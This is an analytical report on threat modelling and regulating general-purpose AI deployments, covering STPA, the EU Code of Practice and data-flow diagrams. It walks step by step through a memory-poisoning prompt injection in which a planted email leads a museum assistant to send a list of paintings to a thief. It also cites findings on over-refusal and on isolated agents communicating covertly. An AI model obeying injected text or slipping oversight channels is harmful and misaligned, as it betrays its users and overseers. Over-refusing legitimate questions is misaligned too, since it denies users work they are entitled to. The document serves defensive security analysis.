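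In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent, which they reconstructed from what real developers and regulators have published. Using a method that checks whether the published rules make sense as a set of controls, they found four important tasks with no named owner, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict the AI. The published rules also named someone who could expand the agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it.

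These gaps are in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may well have people in these roles. But outsiders can't check whether they do, and two of the unassigned tasks, assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries, correspond to legal obligations.

The third method is to look for harm that builds up through ordinary work. Over several months, staff might grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review a growing amount of code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this, because it can happen without any change to the model.

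All of these methods involve a lot of judgment. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They also don't rank the hazards, because that would require data only the companies have. STPA also takes a lot of work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats this effort, not STPA's value, as the main obstacle to wider use. That paper presents a tool that uses a language model to help with the analysis, and then applies STPA to the tool. One hazard was that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

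A control structure also needs a boundary. Carlucci and colleagues put theirs at the edge of the company and treat society as a separate system that the company affects. The victims of an AI-assisted fraud would be outside that boundary, just as they are outside a data-flow diagram. An analyst can draw a wider boundary, and Mylius suggests including regulators and suppliers of computing power. But an analyst who tried to include every customer, and everyone those customers might harm, would again face the original problem of unknown deployments.

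### Whether anyone can enforce the limits

A more practical weakness of operational design domains is that a model's provider can't make customers stay inside one. A car can use a map to check whether it's on a freeway, but a language model usually has only the text it is given, and the same request for a friendly email could come from a gym or a scammer.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models keep to a purpose when their instructions define one. They set up 21 assistants with different jobs and told each one what to answer and what to refuse. They then asked 3,351 factual questions that had nothing to do with these jobs, first plainly and then reworded to look relevant. Three of the larger models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions on average and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's text gives the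 second figure as 70.72%, but its results table shows that this is the increase in percentage points.)

Some models also refused questions they should have answered. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the legitimate ones. Adding a reminder to the prompt helped considerably, raising one Llama model's results by 41%. Lei and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may do better. Most of the questions were also harmless in themselves. But if a model will answer an exam question when it is supposed to be scheduling appointments, its instructions are a weak way to keep it within its domain.

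A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also put limits in its contracts, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. None of these works once people have downloaded a model. The provider can't see what people do with their copies, and anyone who has one can delete the instructions, so the provider can't enforce the stated domain.

The hospital is in a much better position to enforce limits because it decides who can log in, which notes the model receives and where the summaries go. It can do this with ordinary software, whether or not it downloaded the model. An operational design domain therefore works best when the organization that writes it also runs the system.

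Even if every such organization did this well, some risks would be nobody's responsibility. The hospital would assess its summaries and the agency would assess its ads, but neither would have reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and an attacker would not assess their own use. McDermid and colleagues compare such capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the fuel and hydraulic lines around it, so that one failure has effects far beyond the part that failed.

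Separate assessments can also miss a fault that many users share. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same model, each produces 200 summaries a day, and the model drops an allergy from one summary in 100,000. Each hospital would see this about once every 500 days and might put it down to bad luck, even though it would happen about once a day across all the hospitals.

Defenders of assessment by use can reply that other industries don't certify a product for every use either. Carmakers have a standard for analyzing a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one for each wheel, or some other arrangement, and covering every possibility was harder than analyzing an actual design. If this is hard for a motor, it seems unreasonable to expect it for a language model. On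 this view, nobody should treat a model as safe for a use that nobody has assessed, and whoever wants to use it that way should assess it for that use.

This answer is persuasive where a regulator can block a use. A maritime agency, for example, can insist on an assessment before a ship uses AI to plan its voyages. The answer is less persuasive for the many uses that need no approval, and it doesn't help with criminals.

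Researchers at the University of York try to cover both sides in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The four linked parts of their safety case deal with the ethics of using the AI, the whole system around it, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model. The links let a reader trace a technical requirement back to a possible harm. In one example, an AI for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in a drug's dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. Because such changes can injure patients, the researchers retrained the AI to avoid them, and the figure fell to 8%.

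Habli and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that safety depends on context, but they also think some capabilities, such as undermining human oversight, are worrying in any context. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and want people to assess each use once that use is known. This division of work seems right, because only the developer can do the first job before release. But the York argument is a template, and its part on general-purpose models relies on early proposals, which Habli and colleagues acknowledge still lack independent scrutiny.

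## What European rules ask model providers to describe

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms such as serious attacks on infrastructure. The Act is vague about how to do this, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter is probably the most explicit official guidance on what a provider should describe when nobody can draw a diagram of the system.

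The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act.

*Safety & Security Chapter*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies and warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations during training could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

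In one of the opening recitals, the companies that sign recognize that the chapter is for providers of models, not AI systems. They also recognize that they should still consider the system architecture, the other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. The stated reason is that these all influence the model's effects, for example by making a safeguard more or less effective. Gringras's experiments with scaffolding support this.

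### The lists of risk sources

The closest thing to a drawing of the system is a set of lists in an appendix to the chapter. Providers use them to look for possible sources of risk:

| List | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, using tools, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | 10 | Making things up, discriminating, resisting changes to its goals |
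| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools and computing power, degree of human oversight, number of users |

Tools appear twice, because using them is a capability and having access to them is an affordance. An engineer could put some items from the third list on a data-flow diagram, such as connections to physical machinery or to other AI systems. Other items, such as how many people would want to misuse the model and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, describe the wider world and wouldn't appear on one.

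In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) makes a good case for looking beyond capabilities. The study argues that a model with modest general abilities can still be dangerous because of its propensities, where people deploy it, or how many people use it.

A list of affordances doesn't show how the items connect. Suppose a property company uses a model to handle repairs. The model reads tenants' emails, looks up their records and pays contractors through the company's bank, and an employee supervises it. In one version, the employee approves every payment before it reaches the bank. In another, payments go straight to the bank and the employee gets a summary at the end of the month. The list could easily be the same for both versions, with entries for email, records, payments and human oversight. A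 diagram would show the employee between the model and the bank in the first version and outside the payment path in the second.

The example has five parts (the model, the mailbox, the records, the bank and the employee), so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible one-way arrows between them. Including or leaving out each arrow gives over a million possible diagrams. Most of them would make no sense, but the list is consistent with all of them. To write something more specific, such as "an employee approves each payment", a provider would need to know how the property company had set things up.

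### Scenarios and "risk modelling"

The connections are supposed to come from risk scenarios. Under Measure 2.2 of the chapter, providers develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. Those risks must always include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Measure 3.3, providers build on the scenarios, using "state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" to work out the pathways to harm.

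The drafters avoided the term "threat modelling" because, according to the glossary, it "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". The distinction is useful because a provider could otherwise produce a good analysis of attacks on its servers and believe it had done what the Code requires.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls the requirement for risk modeling and estimation a major advance on what companies were doing. Stelling and colleagues later gave companies low scores for risk modeling, which suggests that the companies had much to improve.

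But providers have a lot of freedom in how they do it. Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that leaves the number and detail of scenarios to whatever is "appropriate". Providers must estimate probability and severity, but "moderate" is an acceptable estimate. A provider could therefore meet the wording with a few short scenarios that connect very little.

Providers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers they set in advance. They must define the tiers for the four required risks in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. They are supposed to take everything they have learned into account, but a provider could consider affordances and still define its tiers by capabilities alone.

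Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has to work with definitions that companies partly wrote themselves. Decisions about what counts as safe and when to stop testing affect the result, but companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. It seems sensible for the classification to cover which deployments a provider considers, because a provider that imagines only chatbots will get different scenarios from one that also imagines agents with bank accounts.

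### What providers report before and after release

Before placing a model on the market, a provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances, and how people have used the model and are likely to use it. Architecture here means that of the model, not of the products that contain it. The likely uses include the provider's own use of the model to develop, oversee or test other models.

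The provider also has to explain its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These conditions are somewhat like an operational design domain, but they limit what the provider claims, and a customer who goes beyond them may not know about them.

Under an appendix on testing, providers also have to test the model with scaffolding and tools that match those they expect people to use. They base these expectations on the integrations they are planning or considering, and on known integrations of similar models if they can't rule out that their own will be used similarly. They also have to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. This is a reasonable way to choose test conditions when nobody can list the deployments, but it depends on new products resembling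 old ones.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological risk evaluations have mostly dealt with standard external deployment and have covered other arrangements less consistently. These include trusted access programs, a familiar arrangement in which a company gives selected users special access to a model. The provider sets up these programs itself, so a lack of information about its customers doesn't excuse the gap.

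Measure 3.5 commits providers to monitoring their models after release. They might collect user feedback, study logs in ways that protect privacy, or search software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Providers that run products based on their own models have to monitor the models inside those products. All providers also have to give independent evaluators free access, usually including a version with the fewest safeguards.

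Providers must update the Model Report if there is good reason to think their case for accepting the risk has been seriously weakened. Such reasons include new tools and changes in how people integrate the model. Providers generally have to send updates for their most capable models at least every six months. Monitoring can thus correct a bad guess about deployments, but only after people have started using them.

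### The limit of what the provider knows

Measure 10.1 comes closest to requiring a system model. Providers must keep a detailed description of how their model is integrated into AI systems, including how the software components "build or feed into each other". For the property company, this would mean explaining that the model sends payments to the employee, who sends them to the bank. But providers must do this only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

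How much a provider knows about the systems that use its model depends on how it distributes the model. A company that makes its own chatbot or coding agent knows how the parts fit together and could draw a full data-flow diagram. If a customer uses the model over the internet, the provider receives the requests but may not know what the customer's software does with the answers. If people download the model, the provider may know nothing about most of the systems they build with it.

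The limit therefore allows for gaps in the description, and nobody can say how large they are. It is hard to see what else the drafters could have written, because without the limit providers would have to promise something they couldn't deliver or demand confidential designs from all their customers. But Measure 10.1 doesn't require a provider to seek out missing information, and a provider that asks its customers fewer questions will have less to write down. Other parts of the chapter encourage providers to learn more, including the monitoring duty and a recital about cooperating with companies that modify or build on the model.

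Even a complete description might lack information a security engineer would want. Measure 10.1 covers software components but doesn't mention permissions, where data is stored, or where trust changes. No measure requires providers to derive their scenarios from the description. Providers keep the description for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, in case the AI Office asks for it.

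### The same sentence in the AI Act

The wording of Measure 10.1 goes back to the AI Act, which has separate lists of the documents companies must prepare for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the list for high-risk systems, includes a description of the system architecture that explains how the software components "build on or feed into each other". Nearly the same phrase appears in the list for models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces.

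| | Annex IV, for high-risk systems | Annex XI, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system's intended purpose | The tasks the model is meant to do, and the kinds of system it can become part of |
| Connections | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software | The technical means of building the model into a system |
| System architecture | Required | Required "where applicable", and only for models with systemic risk |
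| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, in view of the intended purpose | Methods and results of evaluations |

For a high-risk system, these items make up much of a system model. The provider knows the system's purpose, components and outside connections, and has to consider risks in view of that purpose. It also has to describe its human oversight and cybersecurity measures. Annex IV doesn't require a data-flow diagram, although an engineer would probably want to draw one. The only pictures it lists show the outside, markings and internal layout of physical products that contain the system.

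The sentence about architecture in Annex XI no longer refers to a definite system. "Where applicable" could mean the provider's own chatbot, its customers' products or something else. The Code is somewhat clearer because it refers to integration into AI systems, and it replaces "where applicable" with a limit based on what the provider knows.

Information about the model is supposed to go the other way, from provider to customer. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists what model providers must tell companies that build on their models, including the technical means of integration. According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, the company's customers can request this kind of documentation through a form. The documentation helps the customer draw a diagram, but it doesn't give the provider a copy of that diagram.

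### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and require companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

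The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It isn't clear whether they also covered system architecture.

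Staffing may limit how closely anyone reads the answers. Just before enforcement began, the office's evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

The companies best placed to describe a whole system don't have to do so yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including the requirement for Annex IV documents, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

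The public will see much less than the AI Office can. Providers publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. The summaries must cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but not the architecture of any system. CSET criticizes this limited disclosure, while AI Frontiers describes even summaries as a significant improvement on what companies published before.

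Companies have started to publish documents under the Code. In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which includes the public summary of its general policy for managing systemic risks but is not a Model Report. It is unclear whether any company has published a Model Report that describes how the parts of the system around its model fit together.

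## What a diagram of a single deployment recovers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows its own programs, data and users, so it can draw the data-flow diagram that the model's provider can't. In the white paper *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) thinks these diagrams need no extension to cover language models or the servers that connect models to tools. In the paper's example, a product runs a downloaded model behind a front end. The team applies STRIDE to the whole system and a second list, PHANTOM-B, to the front end and the model. The name comes from the initials of eight problems: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

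This claim is narrower than it sounds, because Shostack wrote for people who call a model and left out the threats that concern those who train one. The paper doesn't imply that anyone could diagram a general-purpose model before its release. Shostack also keeps the diagram but adds to the list of threats. *ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents a tool that uses AI to read architecture diagrams, also keeps the diagram and adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE.

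Microsoft's recent guidance seems to support the opposite view. In a February 2026 post about its secure development process, Microsoft wrote that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software by blending data, tools and agents into a single platform. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that the same input can produce different outputs, that a model may act on text ordinary software would treat as data, and that tools and memory let one failure spread to other components.

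But Microsoft still tells teams, in *Complete AI threat modeling*, to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions while they design a system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes data-flow diagrams in the minimum documentation for a generative AI product. The disagreement is mostly about how much a team will learn from the diagram.

Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* that a team should instead organize its analysis around assets, the things an attacker would want to read, change or disable. They list eight types, including the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and training data. The team records what each weakness in the system would let an attacker do to each asset. It can then reuse this record whenever researchers publish a new attack, rather than analyzing the whole product again. The method adds to an existing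 threat model, so a team would still need some description of the system to find its weaknesses.

### An email assistant for a museum

Suppose a museum builds an assistant that reads its staff's email, sends replies, books meetings and looks things up on the web. The assistant also keeps notes, so that it can remember who people are and how the staff like things done. The museum pays a supplier for access to a model and reaches it over the internet. Apart from its arrows, the diagram has ten elements:

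| Element | At the museum |
|---|---|
| External entities | The curator who uses the assistant, outside correspondents, the model service, websites |
| Processes | The mail server, the application, the web tool |
| Data stores | The mailbox, the stored memory, the calendar |

The application gathers the text for the model to read, sends it to the model service, and decides whether to carry out the actions requested in the model's reply. It exchanges data in both directions with the curator, the model service, the memory, the calendar and the web tool, which makes ten arrows. The mail server exchanges messages with correspondents, and the web tool exchanges requests and pages with websites, which makes four more. The last three arrows run from the mail server to the mailbox, from the mailbox to the application, and from the application to the mail server.

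With 17 data flows, the counting rules used for the clinic give 8 + 18 + 9 + 51 = 86 questions, compared with 52 for the clinic.

A dotted line around the museum's own computers crosses eight arrows, two each for the curator, the correspondents, the model service and the websites. The curator is the least worrying of the four. As *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, users gain nothing by attacking an assistant that has the same access as they do. The application still has to check that the user is the curator.

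One boundary isn't enough, though, because the mailbox is inside it and strangers wrote much of what the mailbox contains. The attacker in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) needs only the victim's email address. An assistant that searches old mail for background may put any document in the mailbox in front of the model, according to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025). The team should therefore draw a second boundary between the mailbox and the application.

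### One message crosses the boundaries

A thief writes to the museum from a new email account, posing as its insurer, and says that the insurer has changed its address.

1. The message crosses the outer boundary and reaches the mail server. The server checks for viruses and forged sender addresses, finds neither, and puts the message in the mailbox.
2. The curator asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application takes the message across the second boundary and combines it with the developer's instructions, the curator's request, the other new mail and some notes from memory.
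3. The application sends all this to the model service, so the museum's private mail crosses the outer boundary on its way out.
4. The model's reply contains a summary and a request to save the insurer's new address. The application saves it in memory.
5. Two weeks later, the curator asks the assistant to send the insurer a list of the paintings in storage, with their values and locations. The application finds the note, the model's reply gives the new address, and the mail server sends the list to the thief.

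The message contained a false statement that a human assistant might also have believed, but no hidden command. Nobody broke into anything, and every arrow in the diagram carried its usual kind of data.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks of this kind, including one about a colleague's change of address. The attackers could send messages but had no access to the agent or its memory. Across five agents and four models, agents with no special protection stored the planted content about 98% of the time and later used it about 60% of the time. Stricter rules about what to save, combined with a check on each note before the model reads it, greatly reduced the attacks' success rate while leaving the agents useful.

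A note in memory deserves no more trust than the message it came from. After following the message into memory, the team should therefore put the memory on the mailbox's side of the second boundary. The memory had looked safe on the diagram because only the museum's own application writes to it.

### Threats and fixes

These are the main threats that come out of the museum's diagram:

| Data flow | Threat | STRIDE type | Fix |
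|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to application | A stranger's text changes what the assistant does | Tampering | Mark outside text as untrusted, and limit what the assistant can do after reading it |
| Application to memory | A false note outlasts the message it came from | Tampering | Record the source of every note, and ask the curator before saving contact details |
| Model service to application | The reply requests an action the curator never wanted | Elevation of privilege | Have the application check each request against fixed permissions |
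| Application to mail server | Private files go to the wrong person | Information disclosure | Show the curator the full address and ask for approval |
| Application to model service | The supplier keeps copies of the museum's mail | Information disclosure | Send only what the task needs, and limit storage by contract |
| Web tool to websites | Private text leaves inside a web request | Information disclosure | Allow only approved sites |
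| Application to mail server | Nobody can tell why the assistant sent a message | Repudiation | Log the request and the sources behind each action |

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) suggests a quicker way to find the leaks. Its simulated email assistant has tools that bring in untrusted text by reading the inbox, and tools that can take private data out by sending, replying and forwarding. At the museum, outside text comes in through mail and web pages, and data can leave through mail and web requests. Pairing each way in with each way out gives four routes to check. A tool that posts to social media would add two more.

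Asking the curator for approval is probably the easiest fix, but it has limits. *Design Patterns* notes that people can review a message fairly easily on a computer, but much less easily when they are talking to the assistant on a phone. An attacker might also hide data in invisible characters. The museum shouldn't exempt messages to its own staff from approval. Checking only outside messages would still prevent leaks to outsiders, but an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alarm.

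Most of these fixes assume that the model's output could contain any request. GTKlondike, a security consultant, made the point in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early diagram of a language-model application with three trust boundaries. It treats the model's output as untrusted because outsiders can influence it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) likewise advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

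This is how a team can use the method on a component that has no specification. The museum can't predict what the model will request, but it can write an ordinary program that decides which requests to grant. The damage then depends on what the program allows. If the assistant can only draft messages, the thief's address will still appear in the draft, but the curator has a chance to notice it.

Controlling actions does little for the quality of the model's answers. Suppose a stranger's message causes the assistant to leave an urgent loan request out of the morning's summary. The application has no forbidden action to block. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a similar failure at a company's security desk, where text planted by an attacker makes an assistant downgrade a serious alert. They would count this as a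 successful attack even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. To test for it, the museum would have to write down what the assistant must achieve, such as getting urgent requests to the curator the same day, and the data-flow diagram has no place to record this.

### Diagrams of real designs

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi, diagrams an assistant that answers patients' and doctors' questions using medical records. The assistant's design comes from an open-source project. The diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. It produces 163 questions under the clinic's counting rules, and the paper has room to analyze only one element of each kind.

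They drew the model as a process, to which all six STRIDE types apply, because the imagined operator runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. If the operator had called a supplier's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity and asked mainly about spoofing and repudiation. The museum's model service is an external entity for the same reason, so the team asks two questions about it instead of six. But the model is equally unpredictable wherever it runs, so the team has good reason to spend extra time on the arrows to and from it.

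Their analysis places prompt injection both on the arrow from the user and at the model itself. They consider this useful because security staff can filter the input while data scientists train the model to resist. They exclude poisoned training data, which they expect contracts with suppliers to cover. They also exclude over-reliance on the model, because they assume that its outputs are trustworthy. This is a large assumption for a system that gives medical advice, and over-reliance is on Shostack's list of problems.

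A follow-up paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), concluded that threats listed component by component were too vague to rank. It added attack trees, which start with an attacker's goal and work back through the steps needed to reach it. The three goals were interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records and making the system unavailable. On one path, an attacker hides an instruction in an outside source of medical knowledge, the assistant reads it, and the model recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient.

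They score each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A very unlikely event that threatens lives gets 1 × 5 = 5, the same as an almost certain event that harms nobody. Microsoft objects to this kind of multiplication because it makes severe but unlikely failures look acceptable. The company recommends using impact to decide which threats deserve attention, and likelihood to decide how to respond.

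In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a diagram of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, open files and use stored passwords. The diagram's three main trust boundaries lie where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it connects to the network. For each boundary, Zhang and colleagues asked what data an attacker could send across, what powerful operation might follow, and which code lay between the two.

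Zhang and colleagues used the answers, together with 229 published reports of security flaws in OpenClaw, to write rules for programs that scan source code. They then tested the rules on 217 later reports. One scanner found 66.8% of these flaws with the new rules and 21.7% with its standard ones. This is better evidence than most that a diagram of an AI deployment can help find real flaws, though the earlier reports may have contributed more than the diagram did. On current code, the rules raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues exclude failures that depend on the model's judgment, since no scan of the surrounding code would reveal them.

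Dehghantanha's survey includes a diagram of a typical agent and lists the components on which its security depends:

- the model's parameters and the developer's instructions
- the software that runs tools and restricts them
- the store of passwords and keys
- the system that indexes private documents so that the agent can search them

Security engineers call this the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means only that an attacker who gained control of a component could undermine everything else. The base includes the model's parameters but not what the model writes, user input, outside content or the output of tools.

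The museum's supplier holds the parameters, so one trusted component is outside the museum's boundary, where the team can't inspect it. Intel's researchers recommend writing down and justifying assumptions about such components. For example, the museum might assume that the supplier keeps its customers' data separate. If that assumption is false, the team knows which conclusions to reconsider.

### What returns and what stays missing

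The museum gets back much of what the clinic had, but some of what an assessor of the model would want is still missing:

| | Does the diagram help? | At the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes | Three programs and three data stores belong to the museum |
| Entry points | Yes | Mail, web pages, the curator's requests, the model's replies |
| Privileges | Yes, with notes | The application can send mail as the curator, while the model can only ask it to |
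| Data leaving | Yes | Sent mail, web requests, text for the model service |
| Responsible party | Yes | The museum answers for the application and the supplier for the model |
| The model's capability level | No | Whether the model could plan a burglary or find flaws in the mail server |
| Users' purposes | No | Whether the curator wants a letter to a donor or a false history for a stolen painting |
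| Harm beyond the drawing | No | A buyer who pays for the stolen painting |
| All other deployments | No | Everything else that people build on the same model |

If the supplier replaced the model with a far more capable one, nothing on the museum's diagram would change, and the team would still have the same 86 questions. But the new model might be able to help a criminal with things the old one couldn't, and a dishonest curator could ask for that help through the same data flow as before.

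Some designers leave the model's behavior out on purpose. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) covers only what can happen once an agent has the authority to use a company's tools and data. It does not address whether the model is aligned, whether it makes things up, or whether someone can trick it into writing forbidden text. Leaving out these questions is sensible as long as someone else examines the model.

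The division is imperfect because a more capable model may be better at getting around the checks. An application that blocks every request from a weak model might still have a flaw that a stronger model could find and use. The team therefore needs some idea of the model's capabilities even to judge how strong the application's boundaries are.

### Deployments that a developer can draw itself

A model's developer runs some deployments of its own, including its chatbot and the service through which customers reach the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe such a service with five trust boundaries. The right-hand column applies them to the museum:

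| Boundary | Example of a threat to the museum |
|---|---|
| Between a caller and the service's interface | Someone uses the museum's stolen access key |
| Between customers who share the same servers | Another customer infers part of a request from response times |
| Between instructions, user input and outside content within the model's context | A stranger's email steers the assistant |
| Between the customer and the provider | The provider runs a cheaper model than the museum paid for |
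| Between the provider and its own suppliers | Someone tampers with the training data |

The boundary within the context is the hardest for an ordinary diagram to show. At the museum, the developer's instructions, the curator's request and the thief's message all travel to the model service along one arrow. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces this boundary. Microsoft's complaint about collapsing boundaries seems justified here, although the museum can at least label the arrow to show that it carries all three.

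The museum's diagram shows the model service as a single rectangle, which hides the other customers and the provider's suppliers. The provider could draw both, but its diagram would leave out the museum's memory and web tool. The museum can't fix every gap alone. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses and found that every cryptographic or hardware method of protecting customers from the provider requires the provider's cooperation. If the museum bought access through a reseller, it might not be able to verify which model was answering.

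A developer that runs its own chatbot can draw the application as well as the servers. The difficult part is scale, because, as Microsoft points out, a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

Developers also use models internally, for example to write code and run experiments. Diagrams of these deployments are particularly useful because some of the harm people fear from advanced AI would happen inside the company. An agent would need access to the model's parameters to steal them, or to the training code to alter it. A developer can list every agent with such access and remove whatever access the work doesn't require.

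But this protects the developer only if agents use only the connections shown in the diagram. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report in which METR, an AI evaluation organization, and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated through an unplanned channel.

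### Tools that change while the agent runs

The clinic's diagram went out of date when someone wrote a new program, but an agent's data flows can change from one request to the next without anyone at the company writing code.

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* lets the company's model, Claude, search a catalog of hundreds or thousands of tools and load the few it needs, typically three to five. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's software for building agents, with some exceptions. If the museum had a catalog of 300 tools, the team could still draw all of them. The diagram would show every tool the assistant might use, but not which tools it will combine, and there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 possible pairs.

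In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads a company database and then updates a project on an outside service. Reviewers had approved both tools, but using them in that order could send sensitive data out of the company. ToolGuardian therefore checks the sequence of tool calls while the agent is working and blocks this one.

A tool can also change after the team has approved it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a running server add, alter or disable tools. In an example in the documentation, a tool's description changes to "Run the weekly report and email it". If the tool did start sending email, the diagram would need a new arrow out of the company. The server automatically notifies the program that uses the tool, but the person who keeps the diagram may not hear about the change.

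*SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another survey of attacks on agents, gives a more extreme example. An agent booking a business trip to Berlin reads on a blog that a hotel offers a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a code library that the blog recommends. No engineer could have included this library in a diagram in advance, because nobody at the company knew it existed. Yang and colleagues call the dependencies of such agents "open-ended, non-enumerable". The problem of unknown deployments therefore also arises within a single deployment.

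*Agentproof* (2026) checks an agent's plan before it runs, examining every path through the workflow. If the workflow changes during a run, the result may no longer hold, so the operator has to check again or prevent such changes. *ATrust* (2026) instead lets the trust boundary move. At first the boundary contains only the user's request, and a trained filter admits pieces of outside information as the task requires them. This suits tasks that nobody can plan in advance, but the boundary's position depends on what the filter has learned, which engineers can't review as they would a dotted line on a diagram.

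For the museum, a fixed list of tools is probably the better choice. The application can refuse any tool that isn't on the diagram, so a new one won't work until someone has added it and answered the questions about it. The curator will sometimes have to wait for a useful tool. The analysis will still go out of date, because the approved tools and the websites they use will change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that controls that were once adequate can "silently become stale". The team should repeat its tests after each update, including model updates, which don't change the diagram.

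## Text that mixes instructions and data, and designs that enforce the boundary

A language model reads everything for a task as one sequence of text, its context window. In an AI product, that text usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, and material the application has fetched, such as emails, web pages and tool output. The people who wrote these parts have very different rights, so an engineer would want trust boundaries between the parts. But all the text goes into the same circle on the data-flow diagram, and a boundary drawn inside that circle only shows how the engineer hopes the model will behave.

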